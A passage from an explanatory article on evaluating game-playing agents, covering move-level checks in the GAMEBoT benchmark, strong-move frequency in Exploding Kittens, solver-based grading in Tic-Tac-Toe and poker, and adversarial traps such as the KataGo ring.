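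Sokota and colleagues ran into a related problem while building the program. Its search penalises moves that stray far from what the trained network would play. Without that penalty, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 of the network alone. The search uses the network to predict the opponent's moves, and it had started to exploit quirks of the network that other opponents don't share.

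### Checking moves instead of results

A game that lasts 40 moves produces a single result, and a player can win it despite several mistakes. Researchers can learn more from the same game by checking the moves.

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) checks the reasoning of language models before each move. It tests 17 models in eight games, with 20 matches between each pair. Every decision is split into two or three smaller questions that a program can answer. In Surround, for example, two players steer lines that grow as they move, and a player who hits a wall or a line loses. The model has to report what is in the four neighbouring cells, list the possible moves, and say whether those moves lead to a path of at least ten empty cells. A program then checks each answer.

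A match of Surround lasts 84 turns on average, so one match gives up to about 250 answers per model. The answers aren't independent, since a model that misreads the board once will probably do it again, but they show where its play goes wrong. The score for a question is normally the share of correct answers, but when the answer is nearly always "no", a model could score well by always saying "no". For such questions, Lin and colleagues use the F1 score, which gives credit only for finding the rare "yes" cases and penalizes false alarms. GPT-4o averaged 0.52 out of 1 across the questions.

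These scores predicted the match results well, partly because the prompts teach the models a strategy built on the same questions. A model that plays well by another method could lose marks, and a model can answer every question correctly and still choose a bad move.

A simpler measure is how often an agent uses a particular strong move. In Exploding Kittens, a player under attack can pass the attack on with two extra turns added, which Ananda Kumar considers the strongest move in the game. The trained agents did this in 31.9% of their attacks, compared with 3.7% for Gemma-4-31B and 0.6% for Qwen3-30B, although both language models' instructions stated the rule. This suggests a specific fault that can't be identified from their low win rates. Passing the attack on isn't always right, though, so the ideal rate is below 100%, but unknown.

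#### Comparing moves with a solver

In a solved game, a program called a solver can compute whether each move leads to a win, draw or loss if both sides play perfectly afterwards. Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four are solved, and so are chess endings with seven pieces or fewer. With a solver, a tester can count how often an agent's move turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss.

Suppose an agent plays second in Tic-Tac-Toe and its opponent starts in the centre. With perfect play from then on, a corner reply draws and an edge reply loses. An agent that always replies on an edge will still win many games against a random player, which often misses the winning line. Its win rate might look fine, even though the solver would mark the same mistake in every game.

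The solver treats all moves with the same value as equally good. In a lost position, every move counts as correct, even though some set a trap for the opponent and others lose immediately. Two agents may also reach different positions, and the one that plays more complicated games will make more mistakes. The tester can avoid this second problem by giving both agents the same set of positions.

Hidden information makes individual moves much harder to grade. The rock-paper-scissors player from earlier never makes a wrong move, because rock, paper and scissors are all part of optimal play. Its only fault is playing rock 40% of the time instead of a third, which the tester can see only by looking at many moves together. In poker, a solver calculates how often a player should bluff with each hand, so the tester has to compare that with how often the agent does.

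When no solver exists, testers often use a strong program to judge the moves. This works for ordinary positions, but the program's blind spots carry over into the test. While KataGo was building the ring that led to its loss, it estimated that it was far ahead, so it would have judged most of those moves to be sound.

An average over moves can also hide a rare mistake. An agent that goes wrong in one position in 10,000 has a move accuracy of 99.99%, but an opponent who can steer every game into that position could win every time. A tester can check the agent against a collection of known traps. The Go results suggest writing new variations for every test, since programs that had learned to avoid one ring still failed against a slightly different one.
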